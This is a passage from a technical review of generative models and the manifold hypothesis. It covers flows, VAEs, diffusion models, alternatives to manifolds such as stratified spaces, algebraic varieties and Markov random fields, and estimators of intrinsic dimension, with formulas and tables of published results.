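where J_i is the i-th column of the decoder's matrix of derivatives. The ranking depends on how far a small change in latent coordinate i moves the data point. For Gaussian data and a linear flow it matches principal component analysis, which ranks directions by their variance.

However, ordinary flow training does not necessarily concentrate the important variation in a few coordinates. Galperin and Köthe show three equally accurate models of two crescents in the plane. In one, the first coordinate runs along a crescent and the second measures the noise across it, so the second is easy to drop. In another, one coordinate follows the upper crescent and the other follows the lower, and the two are about equally important.

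### Keeping all the information

A flow is invertible, so it discards no information. *SRC-Flow* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) supports compression, but one of its experiments shows how much information a bottleneck can lose. The researchers took the output of a pretrained image network, which has 768 channels for each image patch, compressed it to fewer channels, and reconstructed the images. A separate classifier then labeled them. The classifier's first choice was correct for 82.6% of the images with all 768 channels, 69.1% with 32, and 7.3% with 4.

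The first 32 principal components contained 99.06% of the variance in the features. The share of variance a compressed code can hold is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information survives. Compression also loses the exact likelihood of the image. Jiang and colleagues can compute the exact density of a compressed code, but not of the image, because their decoder is not invertible.

Full-dimensional densities can also be stable from one training set to another. Guth and colleagues trained two copies of their model on sets of photographs with no images in common. When each set had 100,000 images, the two models gave almost the same log-probability to every image. Neither had simply memorised its training set, though they could still share an error.

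Some VAEs also have very large latent spaces. A hierarchical VAE arranges its latent variables in layers, and the distribution of each layer depends on the layers before it:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂|z₁) p(z₃|z₁, z₂) ⋯

Early layers can describe the overall layout at a coarse resolution, and later ones can add detail. The total number of latent values can exceed the number of values in the image. A single layer with 16 latent values at each position of a 64-by-64 colour image has 65,536 in total, while the image itself has 12,288.

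The model does not have to use all its latent coordinates. As in an ordinary VAE, unused coordinates add nothing to the training loss, so training can determine how many carry information. In a comparison by Zhai and colleagues, Child's Very Deep VAE (2021), a model of this kind, scored 3.52 bits per dimension on colour ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 3.81 for the older flow Glow (lower is better).

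### How a diffusion model finds the surface

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, worked out what happens to the density of a diffusion model's noisy training data as the noise level σ goes to zero, assuming that the clean data lie on a smooth surface. Near the surface,

log p_σ(x) = −dist(x)²/(2σ²) + log p*(Π(x)) − ½(D − d*) log(2πσ²) + H(x) + o(1).

Here dist(x) is the distance from x to the surface, Π(x) is the nearest point on it, and p* is the density of the data along it. H(x) depends on the curvature of the surface but not on σ, and o(1) stands for terms that vanish as the noise goes to zero.

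The network learns the score, which is the gradient of this expression:

−(x − Π(x))/σ² + ∇log p*(Π(x)) + ∇H(x) + o(1).

The first part points straight back to the surface and grows like 1/σ². The second part describes how the data are distributed along the surface and stays at order 1, and this difference in growth is the rate separation.

For standard Gaussian data on the x-axis, the score at the point (1, 0.1) is about −10 vertically and −0.99 horizontally when σ = 0.1. When σ = 0.01, the vertical component is −1,000, while the horizontal component barely changes, to −1.00. The vertical component shows where the axis is, and the horizontal component shows how the data are spread along it.

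At low noise, the best denoiser is therefore close to a projection onto the surface. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) derive the same split in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* and note that x plus σ² times the score is approximately Π(x). The training procedure doesn't use the value of d*. To remove noise well, the network has to learn which directions lead off the surface, however many there are.

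Li and colleagues proved that the samples concentrate on the surface even if the error in the score grows as σ falls, provided it grows more slowly than 1/σ². The samples follow the correct distribution only if the error shrinks to zero. Between these two rates, the samples can lie on the surface but follow an arbitrary distribution.

This helps explain why diffusion models produce realistic images, but it is weaker support than it first appears, because a model can find the surface and still learn the wrong distribution on it, much as in manifold overfitting. Diffusion models, however, learn by regression, and at each noise level above zero the correct score has the lowest expected loss. The loss therefore does not favor a wrong distribution, but the model may still have one if training stops too early.

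Li and colleagues suggest settling for the easier goal of sampling uniformly from the surface, which requires only the looser accuracy. They changed one line of a standard sampling algorithm so that it provably does this. Uniform samples would be useful for exploring what kinds of images are possible, but not for reproducing how common each kind is.

### An experiment with two intrinsic dimensions

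In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) proved a much more general counterpart to the error bound for diffusion models on a flat subspace. With a suitable network and training procedure, the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions falls roughly as n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training examples and d* is a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. Their definition of d* does not require a manifold, a smooth density or bounded data.

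Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on images whose intrinsic dimension they could control. A pretrained image generator, BigGAN, turns 128 latent numbers into a picture. They let either 10 or 100 of these numbers vary and set the rest to zero, which limited the intrinsic dimension of the images to 10 or 100. They did this separately for basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish. Each dataset had 11,000 images, which they shrank to 28 by 28 pixels, so D was 2,352.

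They trained pixel-space diffusion models on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the images and kept the last 1,000 for testing. Every model used the same network, 50 passes through the data and 1,000 denoising steps. They then used FID to compare 256 generated images with 256 held-out ones, and repeated each measurement ten times. The models trained on 10-dimensional data had substantially lower FID scores at every training-set size, and the gap widened slightly as the training sets grew.

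So the intrinsic dimension made a clear difference even though the model always had 2,352 latent coordinates. The experiment did not vary the ambient dimension D, so it cannot show that D is unimportant, and it included no model with a small latent space. FID computed from only 256 images is also biased upwards. This bias may be larger for the more varied 100-dimensional data, which would explain part of the gap.

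At the theoretical rate of n^(−1/d*), halving the error takes 2^(d*) times as much data, which is about 1,000 times if the intrinsic dimension d* is 10 and 10³⁰ times if it is 100. If photographs have around 100 intrinsic dimensions or more, diffusion models must benefit from some regularity in the data besides low intrinsic dimension.

### Holes, gaps and noisy flows

A flow maps the whole latent space onto the whole data space, continuously and with a continuous inverse, so with a Gaussian latent distribution its density is positive everywhere. It can therefore only approximate a distribution whose support has holes or separate pieces, by making the density very low in the regions that should be empty.

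The approximation requires a steep map. Suppose the data lie in two intervals of length 1, half in each, with a gap of length 1 between them. If the flow puts a probability of 0.001 in the gap, the latent values that land there occupy an interval about 0.0025 wide. The flow has to stretch this interval by a factor of 400, and by 4,000 if the probability falls to 0.0001. Small numerical errors grow by the same factor, which adds to the numerical problems that thin supports already cause.

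This is a strong objection to flows, but only partly an argument for a small latent space. Any continuous decoder turns a Gaussian into a distribution whose support is in one piece, whatever the latent dimension. Unlike a flow, an autoencoder's decoder can send several codes to the same point. For example, the map z ↦ (cos z, sin z) wraps a line around a circle and leaves the middle empty. A two-step model can also fit a distribution of codes that has gaps.

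The deterministic version of a diffusion model is invertible down to any noise level above zero, so it has the same limitation as a flow. The random version adds fresh noise at each sampling step, so the final image is no longer a continuous function of the starting noise alone.

Noisy flows are one answer to these problems. They add Gaussian noise to the data, which gives the data themselves a positive density everywhere, so an exact map exists, though it can still be steep if the gaps are much wider than the noise. The amount of noise is hard to choose. According to Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, too little noise makes training unstable and gives images with rich texture but poor overall structure, while too much gives good structure but blurred detail.

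SoftFlow (2020) trains one flow at many noise levels, with the level as an extra input, and generates data with the level set to zero. Chen and colleagues also train their model, iTARFlow, at many noise levels, but never below 0.01, because the likelihood becomes unbounded near the data manifold. iTARFlow first generates an image at a high noise level, then removes the noise in about ten small steps, following the gradient of its own log-density.

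Most of the gain seems to come from iTARFlow's noise removal, a procedure borrowed from diffusion models. A small TarFlow had an FID of 5.22 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels when it cleaned its own samples in one step. Cleaning them with a separately trained iTARFlow reduced this to 2.08, almost the same as iTARFlow's own 2.05.

### TarFlow and its successors

TarFlow cuts an image into patches and processes them in order. In each layer, a transformer reads the earlier patches and computes a shift μ and a log-scale α for the next one:

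z_i = (x_i − μ(x_<i)) · exp(−α(x_<i)).

Here x_<i stands for all patches before patch i. As in earlier flows, the matrix of derivatives is triangular, and its log-determinant is minus the sum of the α values. The next layer processes the patches in reverse order, which lets information travel both ways.

Zhai and colleagues also tried the same network with the coupling layers of older flows, which leave half the coordinates unchanged, and the FID rose from 5.7 to 20.4. Both versions had D latent coordinates, so some of the earlier weakness of flows came from their layers rather than their dimension. *Jet* (2024) describes another recent flow built from transformers.

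TarFlow had better likelihood scores than every model Zhai and colleagues compared it with. The scores below are for colour ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels. The last model is by Guth and colleagues, who reported its score separately.

| Model | Type | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | Flow with coupling layers | 3.81 |
| Flow++ | Flow with coupling layers | 3.69 |
| Very Deep VAE | Hierarchical VAE | 3.52 |
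| Variational diffusion model | Diffusion | 3.40 |
| Flow matching | Continuous flow | 3.31 |
| Neural flow diffusion model | Diffusion | 3.20 |
| TarFlow | Transformer flow | 2.99 |
| Dual score matching | Energy-based model | 3.36 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Guth and colleagues warn that preprocessing, the type of estimate, and the conversion from continuous densities to discrete probabilities can shift a score by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. ImageNet has two versions at this size, and the smoother resizing used for one of them changes scores by about 0.3 on its own. The VAE's score is an upper bound on its negative log-likelihood, TarFlow's comes from an exactly normalised density, and Guth and colleagues' is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

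TarFlow's lead over Glow, 0.82 bits per dimension or about 10,000 bits per image, is too large to dismiss in this way. Its lead over flow matching is smaller, at 0.32 bits per dimension, but according to Guth and colleagues, flow matching used the smoother images, which are easier to model. Correcting for this difference would widen TarFlow's lead.

Even a real lead in likelihood is weak evidence that a model gets the proportions of different kinds of images right. A model that made one kind ten times too rare would lose only 3.3 bits on each such image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. The score of 2.99 also comes from a TarFlow trained with dequantisation noise, with which sampling failed. The versions that generate good images use more noise and have no comparable likelihood.

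The gap in image quality between flows and diffusion models has narrowed. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the best TarFlow had an FID of 2.66 and iTARFlow reached 1.68, close to the 1.55 of a strong diffusion model. But *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still describes flows as difficult to scale to images because of numerical instability and architectural restrictions.

Some of TarFlow's successors no longer use a latent space as large as the data. *STARFlow* (2025) applies the same kind of flow to the codes of a VAE, and SRC-Flow applies it to compressed features. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a flow on all 768 channels had an FID of 3.58 on 256×256 images. Nearly doubling the network's width only reduced this to 3.54, but compressing the features to 32 channels reduced it to 1.65. With 4 channels it was 3.53, about as bad as with no compression.

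This is good evidence that current flows have trouble with redundant dimensions. It does not show that all full-dimensional models have trouble with them, because a diffusion model on the same 768 channels reached 1.13, although it trained for longer. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to a diffusion model's ability to spread its learning over many noise levels and adjust them to the dimension of the data, whereas a flow has to learn a single map that handles every channel at once.

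## The view that data are low-dimensional but not a manifold

Much of the theory on both sides of this dispute assumes that the data lie on a manifold, including the guarantee for two-step models and the analysis of how diffusion models find the data's surface. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. They accept that real data have low-dimensional structure but regard being low-dimensional and being a manifold as unrelated properties.

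### What a manifold requires

A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so a line joined to a sphere is not one. A manifold also cannot branch. Jones and Lanners give the example of three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y. This shape is one-dimensional, but removing the junction splits its surroundings into three pieces, whereas removing a point from a line leaves two. A smooth manifold cannot have corners either. The letter V is a manifold under the looser definition that requires only continuous maps, because we can straighten it without tearing it, but it has no tangent line at its lowest point.

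Conversely, a sphere of dimension 999,999 in a space of 1,000,000 dimensions is a smooth manifold. Knowing that the data lay on it would not let a designer use fewer latent coordinates, because a sphere needs one more coordinate than its dimension.

Jones and Lanners also believe that most real data have branches and a varying dimension. Their example is a set of points that is two-dimensional in one patch and one-dimensional elsewhere, but it does not show how common such shapes are in practice. Departures from a manifold also do not always matter. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) points out that methods which use only small neighbourhoods still work wherever the data locally resemble a manifold, so for these methods the manifold hypothesis "need only be a metaphor". This argument does not apply to a model that uses the same latent dimension for the whole dataset.

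### Separate manifolds for separate classes

The mildest change to the hypothesis is to allow several manifolds of different dimensions. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, assume that the support consists of connected pieces that do not touch, each with its own dimension. They would expect a handwritten 8 to have more factors of variation than a handwritten 1. Separate manifolds of equal dimension still form a manifold, so only the differences in dimension contradict the ordinary hypothesis.

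Brown and colleagues looked for gaps using the fact that a continuous decoder cannot split a Gaussian into separate pieces. If each class of image has its own piece, training a separate model on each class should work better than training one on everything. They compared the two approaches using Wasserstein autoencoders, which add a penalty that pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution, and gave both the same amount of computation. As a control, they trained separate models on random groups of images. The scores below are FID, where lower is better.

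| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One model per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One model per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |

The class-by-class models beat the single model on four of the five datasets, although on SVHN the random groups did even better and the scores varied a lot between runs. When Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with VAEs, the class-by-class models scored best on the same four. They attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to its small classes, which have only 500 images each. Splitting that dataset into ten clusters instead of 100 classes lowered the score to 134.3, which supports their explanation.

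A gap is only one possible reason for these results. Separate models could still do better even if a narrow bridge of rare, ambiguous images connected the support of two classes.

Brown and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class from the distances between neighbouring images. In five of six datasets, the estimates differed widely between classes, and much more than between random subsamples of the same class, so chance cannot explain the differences, though bias might. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimators of this type underestimate high dimensions, and more severely as the true dimension rises. This bias alone would shrink real differences rather than create false ones. But classes may also differ in how sharply their manifolds bend or how evenly the images cover them, which can affect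 the estimates too.

If the dimensions differ, a single latent dimension must be wrong for some classes. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a two-step model, a VAE followed by a flow, on each class. Giving each class its own estimated dimension brought no consistent gain over using the same d for all of them. The FID improved from 76.9 to 74.5 on MNIST but worsened from 198.8 to 201.4 on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that compressing the images at all removes hundreds or thousands of surplus dimensions, while adjusting d to each class removes at most a few tens.

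The choice of latent dimension mattered more in an artificial dataset whose two halves differed more in dimension. Half of its 128,000 images were ordinary BigGAN pictures of golden retrievers, with an estimated dimension of 22. For the other half, Brown and colleagues let only one of BigGAN's latent numbers vary, so the true dimension was at most 1, though the estimate was 3. The estimate for the whole dataset was 5. Models with 22 latent coordinates for the first half and 3 for the second had a much lower FID than models with 5 for each. The advantage was smaller when three or five latent numbers varied in the second half.

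However, they did not try 22 coordinates for both halves. The damage may have come entirely from representing the more varied images with only five coordinates. In that case, one fixed d would have worked, provided it was large enough for the most varied class.

### Shapes with crossings

A stratified space is a union of manifolds, called strata, that may intersect and may have different dimensions. It can describe data shaped like a letter Y, which a union of manifolds that never touch cannot. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* develops a theory of generative models for such data. The theory assumes that the strata cross at an angle and that the crossings have a lower dimension than the strata, so a data point has probability zero of landing exactly on a crossing.

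Crossings still cause trouble because a good denoiser at low noise sends each point to the nearest point on the data's surface, and a point near a crossing may have two nearest points. If the data lie on the two axes of the plane, the point (0.01, 0.01) is equally close to (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), and such ties occur arbitrarily close to the origin. The proofs therefore treat a small region around the crossings separately from the rest of the space.

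One of the paper's two methods is a mixture of VAEs with different latent dimensions. But a single latent space can also represent a stratified distribution. One coordinate selects a patch of a stratum, and the others give the position on that patch. There are as many position coordinates as the highest-dimensional stratum has dimensions, so lower-dimensional strata leave some unused. A fixed d can therefore work if it is large enough for the highest-dimensional stratum, although the exact map jumps between patches and a continuous decoder can only approximate the jumps. The paper's other method is a diffusion model, which needs no choice of d and can be used to estimate the dimension of each stratum.

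Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Variety Hypothesis*, describe the shape of the data with polynomial equations. A real algebraic variety is the set of points where one or more polynomials equal zero. For example, xy = 0 gives the two axes of the plane, which cross at the origin, and x⁴ = x² − y² gives a figure eight. Different parts of a variety can also have different dimensions. For example, xz = 0 and yz = 0 together give a plane with a line through it.

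The variety hypothesis is that the data lie near a variety of a given dimension whose polynomials have at most a given degree. Lerario and colleagues proved that about

(1/ε²) · log(c₁ / (ε^c₂ · δ))

samples are enough to test it, where ε is the tolerated mean squared distance from the variety and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the ambient dimension, so the formula does not show that the test would be feasible for images. Lerario and colleagues proved that a suitable algorithm exists but did not build one.

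The hypothesis is also of little help in choosing d. It limits the number of directions in which the data can vary at any point, but the equations only determine which points belong to the shape, and a decoder has to generate those points from latent coordinates.

### Local dependence instead of low dimension

Perhaps models can learn image distributions from ordinary datasets without any low-dimensional support. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* gives an explanation based on independence between distant pixels. A Markov random field is a distribution with a graph that connects the pixels that may depend on each other directly. If a set of pixels separates two regions of the graph, the regions are independent once we know the values in that set. For a positive density, this means that

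p(x) = ∏ ψ_C(x_C),

with one function ψ_C for each clique C, a group of pixels that all have connections to one another. A model can then learn many functions of a few pixels each, instead of one function of all D.

If the largest clique has r pixels and the density is reasonably smooth, the error of a suitable neural network falls roughly as n^(−1/(4+r)). Without the graph, the best possible rate is n^(−1/(2+D)), where D is the total number of pixels. For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, the paper proposes connecting each pixel to all others within two steps, diagonal steps included. The largest cliques are then 3 × 3 blocks, so r = 9. Halving the error takes about 8,000 (2¹³) times as much data, compared with about 10³⁰⁹ times without the graph.

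The evidence for such small cliques is thin. Plots of CIFAR-10 images show a strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. But among images in which one neighbour of a pixel had close to its median brightness, the pixel was almost uncorrelated with another four columns away. These plots compare only two pixels at a time, whereas the model implies that once we know a strip two pixels wide down the middle of a photograph, the left half gives no further information about the right. That is hard to believe if the left half shows the front of a car. For a larger photograph of a cat, the paper suggests connecting pixels within six steps of each other. If diagonal steps are allowed, r is then 49, and halving the error takes about 10¹⁶ times as much data.

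The theorem assumes a density that is positive everywhere, so the intrinsic dimension is D and any smaller latent space loses information. The savings must come from a network that uses local dependence, which a full-dimensional model can do. The paper presents this as a complement to the manifold hypothesis, in which small patches have manifold-like structure and distant patches are independent.

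### A test on language-model tokens

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the hypothesis on text instead of images. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The paper examines the embeddings in four models.

On a d*-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d*, so plotting the count against r on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope d*. Around the token # in GPT2, for example, the slope is about 53. The null hypothesis for each token is that its neighbourhood belongs to a smooth manifold that does not bend too sharply. The test rejects this if the slope changes significantly, at the 0.001 level, within a chosen range of distances. A looser null hypothesis,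 the fiber bundle, allows extra directions of small-scale variation around a simpler manifold. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall but not rise as the distance grows.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections, smaller and larger distances | Median dimension, smaller and larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 and 7 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
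| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 | 108 and 5 |

The test rejected a manifold for about one token in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance would produce nearly as many rejections, about 50 in GPT2 and 32 in Mistral7B. But Robinson and colleagues say they accounted for multiple testing. The smallest p-value in each model is also between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would remain significant after a standard correction. At least one neighbourhood in every model therefore conflicts with the null hypothesis.

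Failing the test does not show that these neighbourhoods contain branches or corners. Robinson and colleagues chose the range of distances by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and a smooth manifold that bends more sharply than they assumed would also fail. A gently curved manifold might fail too if the tokens cover it unevenly. The test does not identify the shape of a neighbourhood that fails, and passing does not prove that a neighbourhood is a manifold.

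Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic problem that a vocabulary is a finite set of points, so its exact dimension is zero. One can always take more photographs to fill in the surface between existing ones, but GPT2 has only 50,257 tokens. One can only use the test to check whether the tokens look like a sample from some smooth surface.

The dimension estimates may matter more than the rejections for choosing d. In Mistral7B, the middle half of the estimates at small distances ranged from 9 to 220, and the median was much lower at larger distances. If these estimates are even roughly right, no single latent dimension suits every token, or even every scale around one token. However, they were measured on embeddings that a network learned, so they are weak evidence about photographs.

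### Can the hypothesis be tested?

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so no dataset could contradict the manifold hypothesis without a limit on how complicated the manifold may be. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* therefore considers only manifolds in a ball of radius 1 with a given dimension d*, a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ.

The reach is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two parallel lines a distance h apart have reach h/2, and two crossing lines have reach zero. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes that the reach also limits how sharply the manifold can bend, since the radius of curvature is never smaller than the reach.

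The limit on volume prevents a manifold from winding through the whole space. For example, a curve needs a length of about 50 to pass within 0.01 of every point in a unit square. For surfaces, a limit on area is not enough, because a surface can have a thin tube reaching each data point, and the total area of the tubes goes to zero as they become thinner. A minimum reach of τ excludes tubes with a radius below τ.

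Given these limits, the test of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan gives one of two answers. One is that some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data. The other is that no manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ comes within ε/C. Here C depends only on d*. In borderline cases both statements can be true, and either answer is then correct. The number of samples required is of the order of

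(N log⁴(N/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V · (τ^(−d*) + (ετ)^(−d*/2)).

The ambient dimension D does not appear. But if d* = 20 and τ = 0.1, the term τ^(−d*) is 10²⁰, and the computing time grows exponentially with a quantity that includes this term. Robinson and colleagues add that nobody can use the test in practice because the paper does not give values for key constants.

A practical version would still require choosing V and τ. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that researchers can rarely observe the reach or even the dimension of realistic data. They instead measured volume, curvature and reach on specially built image sets, such as images of simple shapes whose size, angle and position vary in small, regular steps.

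Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved how little the hypothesis says about distances without such limits. Take any finite set of points and any distances d(x, y) between them that satisfy the triangle inequality. For every ε above zero, one can place the points on a smooth closed surface M in ordinary three-dimensional space so that

d(x, y) ≤ d_M(x, y) ≤ (1 + ε) · d(x, y),

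where d_M is the length of the shortest path along the surface.

The proof joins every pair of points by a line in space, with the points placed so that no lines cross. It bends each line into waves until it is slightly longer than the required distance, then thickens the lines into thin tubes. The surface is the outer wall of these tubes, and a path along it is about as long as the corresponding path through the network of lines. The surface is smooth but extremely complicated, with (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 handles for n points, or 498,501 for 1,000 points.

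The small error ε is unavoidable. If the arms of a letter Y have length 1, its three tips are each at distance 1 from the junction and 2 from one another. No smooth surface can have exactly these distances. Shortest paths on a smooth surface do not turn corners, so every two of the three paths leaving the junction would have to point in opposite directions, which is impossible. But the distances on a Y-shaped tube get arbitrarily close to these as the tube gets thinner. Distances between finitely many points, measured with any error, therefore cannot prove that a shape branches unless we limit how thin the tubes may be.

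The theorem concerns distances along the surface, not the positions of data in the ambient space. The surface also depends on the particular points, so there is no reason to expect new data to fall near it. A practical test is therefore to fit a manifold of limited complexity to part of a dataset and measure how far the remaining data lie from it. A poor fit is evidence only against manifolds within those complexity limits.

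The alternatives also need limits, because any finite set of points is both a union of zero-dimensional manifolds and an algebraic variety, and any distribution is a Markov random field on a graph that connects every pair of pixels. Unions of manifolds and stratified spaces include single manifolds as a special case, so they can always fit the data at least as well. A fair comparison must control for this flexibility. Brown and colleagues partly controlled for it by holding computation fixed and including random groups, but their separate models still had more parameters in total than the single model.

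## What measurements of intrinsic dimension show

MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Published estimates of its intrinsic dimension range from about 13 to more than 180. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in the estimators. The rest arises because the number of directions in which data vary depends on how small a variation one counts.

### Distances to nearest neighbours

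The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (2004) uses the distances from a data point to its nearest neighbours. Like the test on tokens described earlier, it relies on the number of points within a small distance r growing in proportion to r^d*. Let T_i be the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. If the data lie evenly around x, then log(T_k/T_i) averages about 1/d* over the closer neighbours. The estimate is the inverse of that average, which Schulte and Rügamer write as

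d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k(x)/T_i(x)) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1. One then combines the estimates from all the data points. A popular variant, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

The distances become less informative as the dimension rises. Half of the neighbours within distance T_k should lie within 0.71 T_k in two dimensions, 0.986 T_k in 50 dimensions and 0.993 T_k in 100. To tell 50 dimensions from 100, the estimator has to detect a difference of less than 1% in the distances.

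Nearest neighbours in high dimensions are also far away. If 60,000 points (the size of the MNIST training set) fill a 100-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest the centre is typically about 90% of the way to the edge. A neighbourhood then spans most of the dataset and reaches its boundary, beyond which there are no more points. The number of neighbours therefore grows too slowly with distance, and the dimension estimate is too low.

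*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) builds on DANCo, an estimator that reduces this error. DANCo compares the data with simulated samples of each candidate dimension, which have the same boundary effects. It also uses the angles between the directions to neighbouring points. Estimates from angles tend to be too high and those from distances too low, so the errors partly cancel. On clean test data, DANCo is among the most accurate estimators.

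In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, and linked a lower intrinsic dimension to a smaller need for training data. Their estimates were probably too low. In *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (2024), Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues tried the same estimator on artificial images with exactly 100 factors of variation and got estimates between 34 and 40, so they advise caution with the 2021 figures.

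### The rank of the score vectors

Stanczuk and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses a trained diffusion model. At low noise, the score points almost straight back to the data's surface, so the scores at many noisy copies of an image x should span the D − d* directions that lead off the surface. Subtracting the number of these directions from D gives d*.

The method adds a little Gaussian noise to x, evaluates the score there, and repeats this 4D times. The resulting vectors become the columns of a matrix S(x). Its singular values measure how far the vectors extend in each of D perpendicular directions, so D − d* of them should be large and d* should be small. The method puts the boundary at the largest drop between one singular value and the next, and estimates

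d̂(x) = D − rank S(x),

where the rank is the number of large singular values.

In the earlier example of Gaussian data on the x-axis of the plane, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives scores whose vertical component is typically about 100, while the horizontal component at x = 1 is about 1. The matrix therefore has one large singular value and one small one, so the estimated dimension is 2 − 1 = 1.

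Stanczuk and colleagues compared this method with several others on data of known dimension and on MNIST. The flow-based method in the table estimates the dimension from a trained normalizing flow, and local PCA fits a flat subspace to each neighbourhood. The ranges for Levina–Bickel come from using 5 or 20 neighbours.

| Data | True dimension | Score rank | Flow-based | Levina–Bickel | Local PCA |
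|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9.5–9.6 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 51 | 34.0–35.5 | 51 |
| Curve winding through 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Images of squares | 100 | 100 | 94.2 | 34.4–37.7 | 78 |
| Images of blurred blobs | 100 | 98 | 56.3 | 35.3–39.7 | 18 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 182 | 13.3–14.1 | 38 |

The score-rank estimates for MNIST digits ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, out of 784 dimensions. These are the highest estimates from several images of each digit, not typical values. Stanczuk and colleagues used the highest because it had been the most accurate on their test data. But if some 9s can vary in more ways than others, 152 describes the most variable 9 they tried.

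They also trained autoencoders with different latent dimensions on MNIST. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 latent coordinates and levelled off at a latent dimension near the score-rank and flow-based estimates. This is good evidence that 13 is too low, but weaker evidence for 152 in particular, because an autoencoder can need more coordinates than the data have intrinsic dimensions, as with the teapot photographs.

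Other researchers had less success with the method. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that with the recommended settings it usually returned a value close to the ambient dimension. For 900-dimensional data in a 1,000-dimensional space, its average error was 100, the same as returning 1,000 every time. They had adapted the method to a slightly different kind of diffusion model, and choosing the noise level automatically improved the results a lot. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* uses a version that looks for the largest ratio between singular values instead of the largest difference. It describes the approach as more robust to noise than nearest-neighbour methods but computationally demanding.

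### How fast the density falls as noise is added

A third approach measures how the density at a data point changes with the amount of added noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then for small σ

log p_σ(x) = (d* − D) · log σ + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as σ goes to zero. Noise spreads probability in the D − d* directions off the surface, so doubling σ divides the density by 2^(D − d*). Along the surface, the probability that leaves x is replaced by probability from nearby points. In the plane, doubling the noise hardly changes the density inside a solid square, but halves it on a line segment and quarters it at a single point. These shapes have dimensions 2, 1 and 0.

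*LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an estimator. It adds noise to the data at several levels, trains a normalizing flow at each level, and fits a line to the log-density of x against log σ. The line's slope estimates d* − D. On simple data with up to 4,000 dimensions, most of the estimates were within 5% of the truth, whereas nearly all the other methods the paper tested failed above 100 dimensions.

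Training so many flows is expensive. Kamkari and colleagues' estimator, FLIPD, needs only one diffusion model, because the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise is added, gives the slope directly from the score s. For a diffusion model that adds noise without shrinking the data, the estimate is

FLIPD(x) = D + σ² · (tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²),

where the trace adds up how quickly each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. Near a flat surface, the score changes at a rate of −1/σ² in each of the D − d* directions off the surface. The trace is therefore about −(D − d*)/σ². At a point on the surface the other terms vanish as σ falls, which leaves D − (D − d*) = d*.

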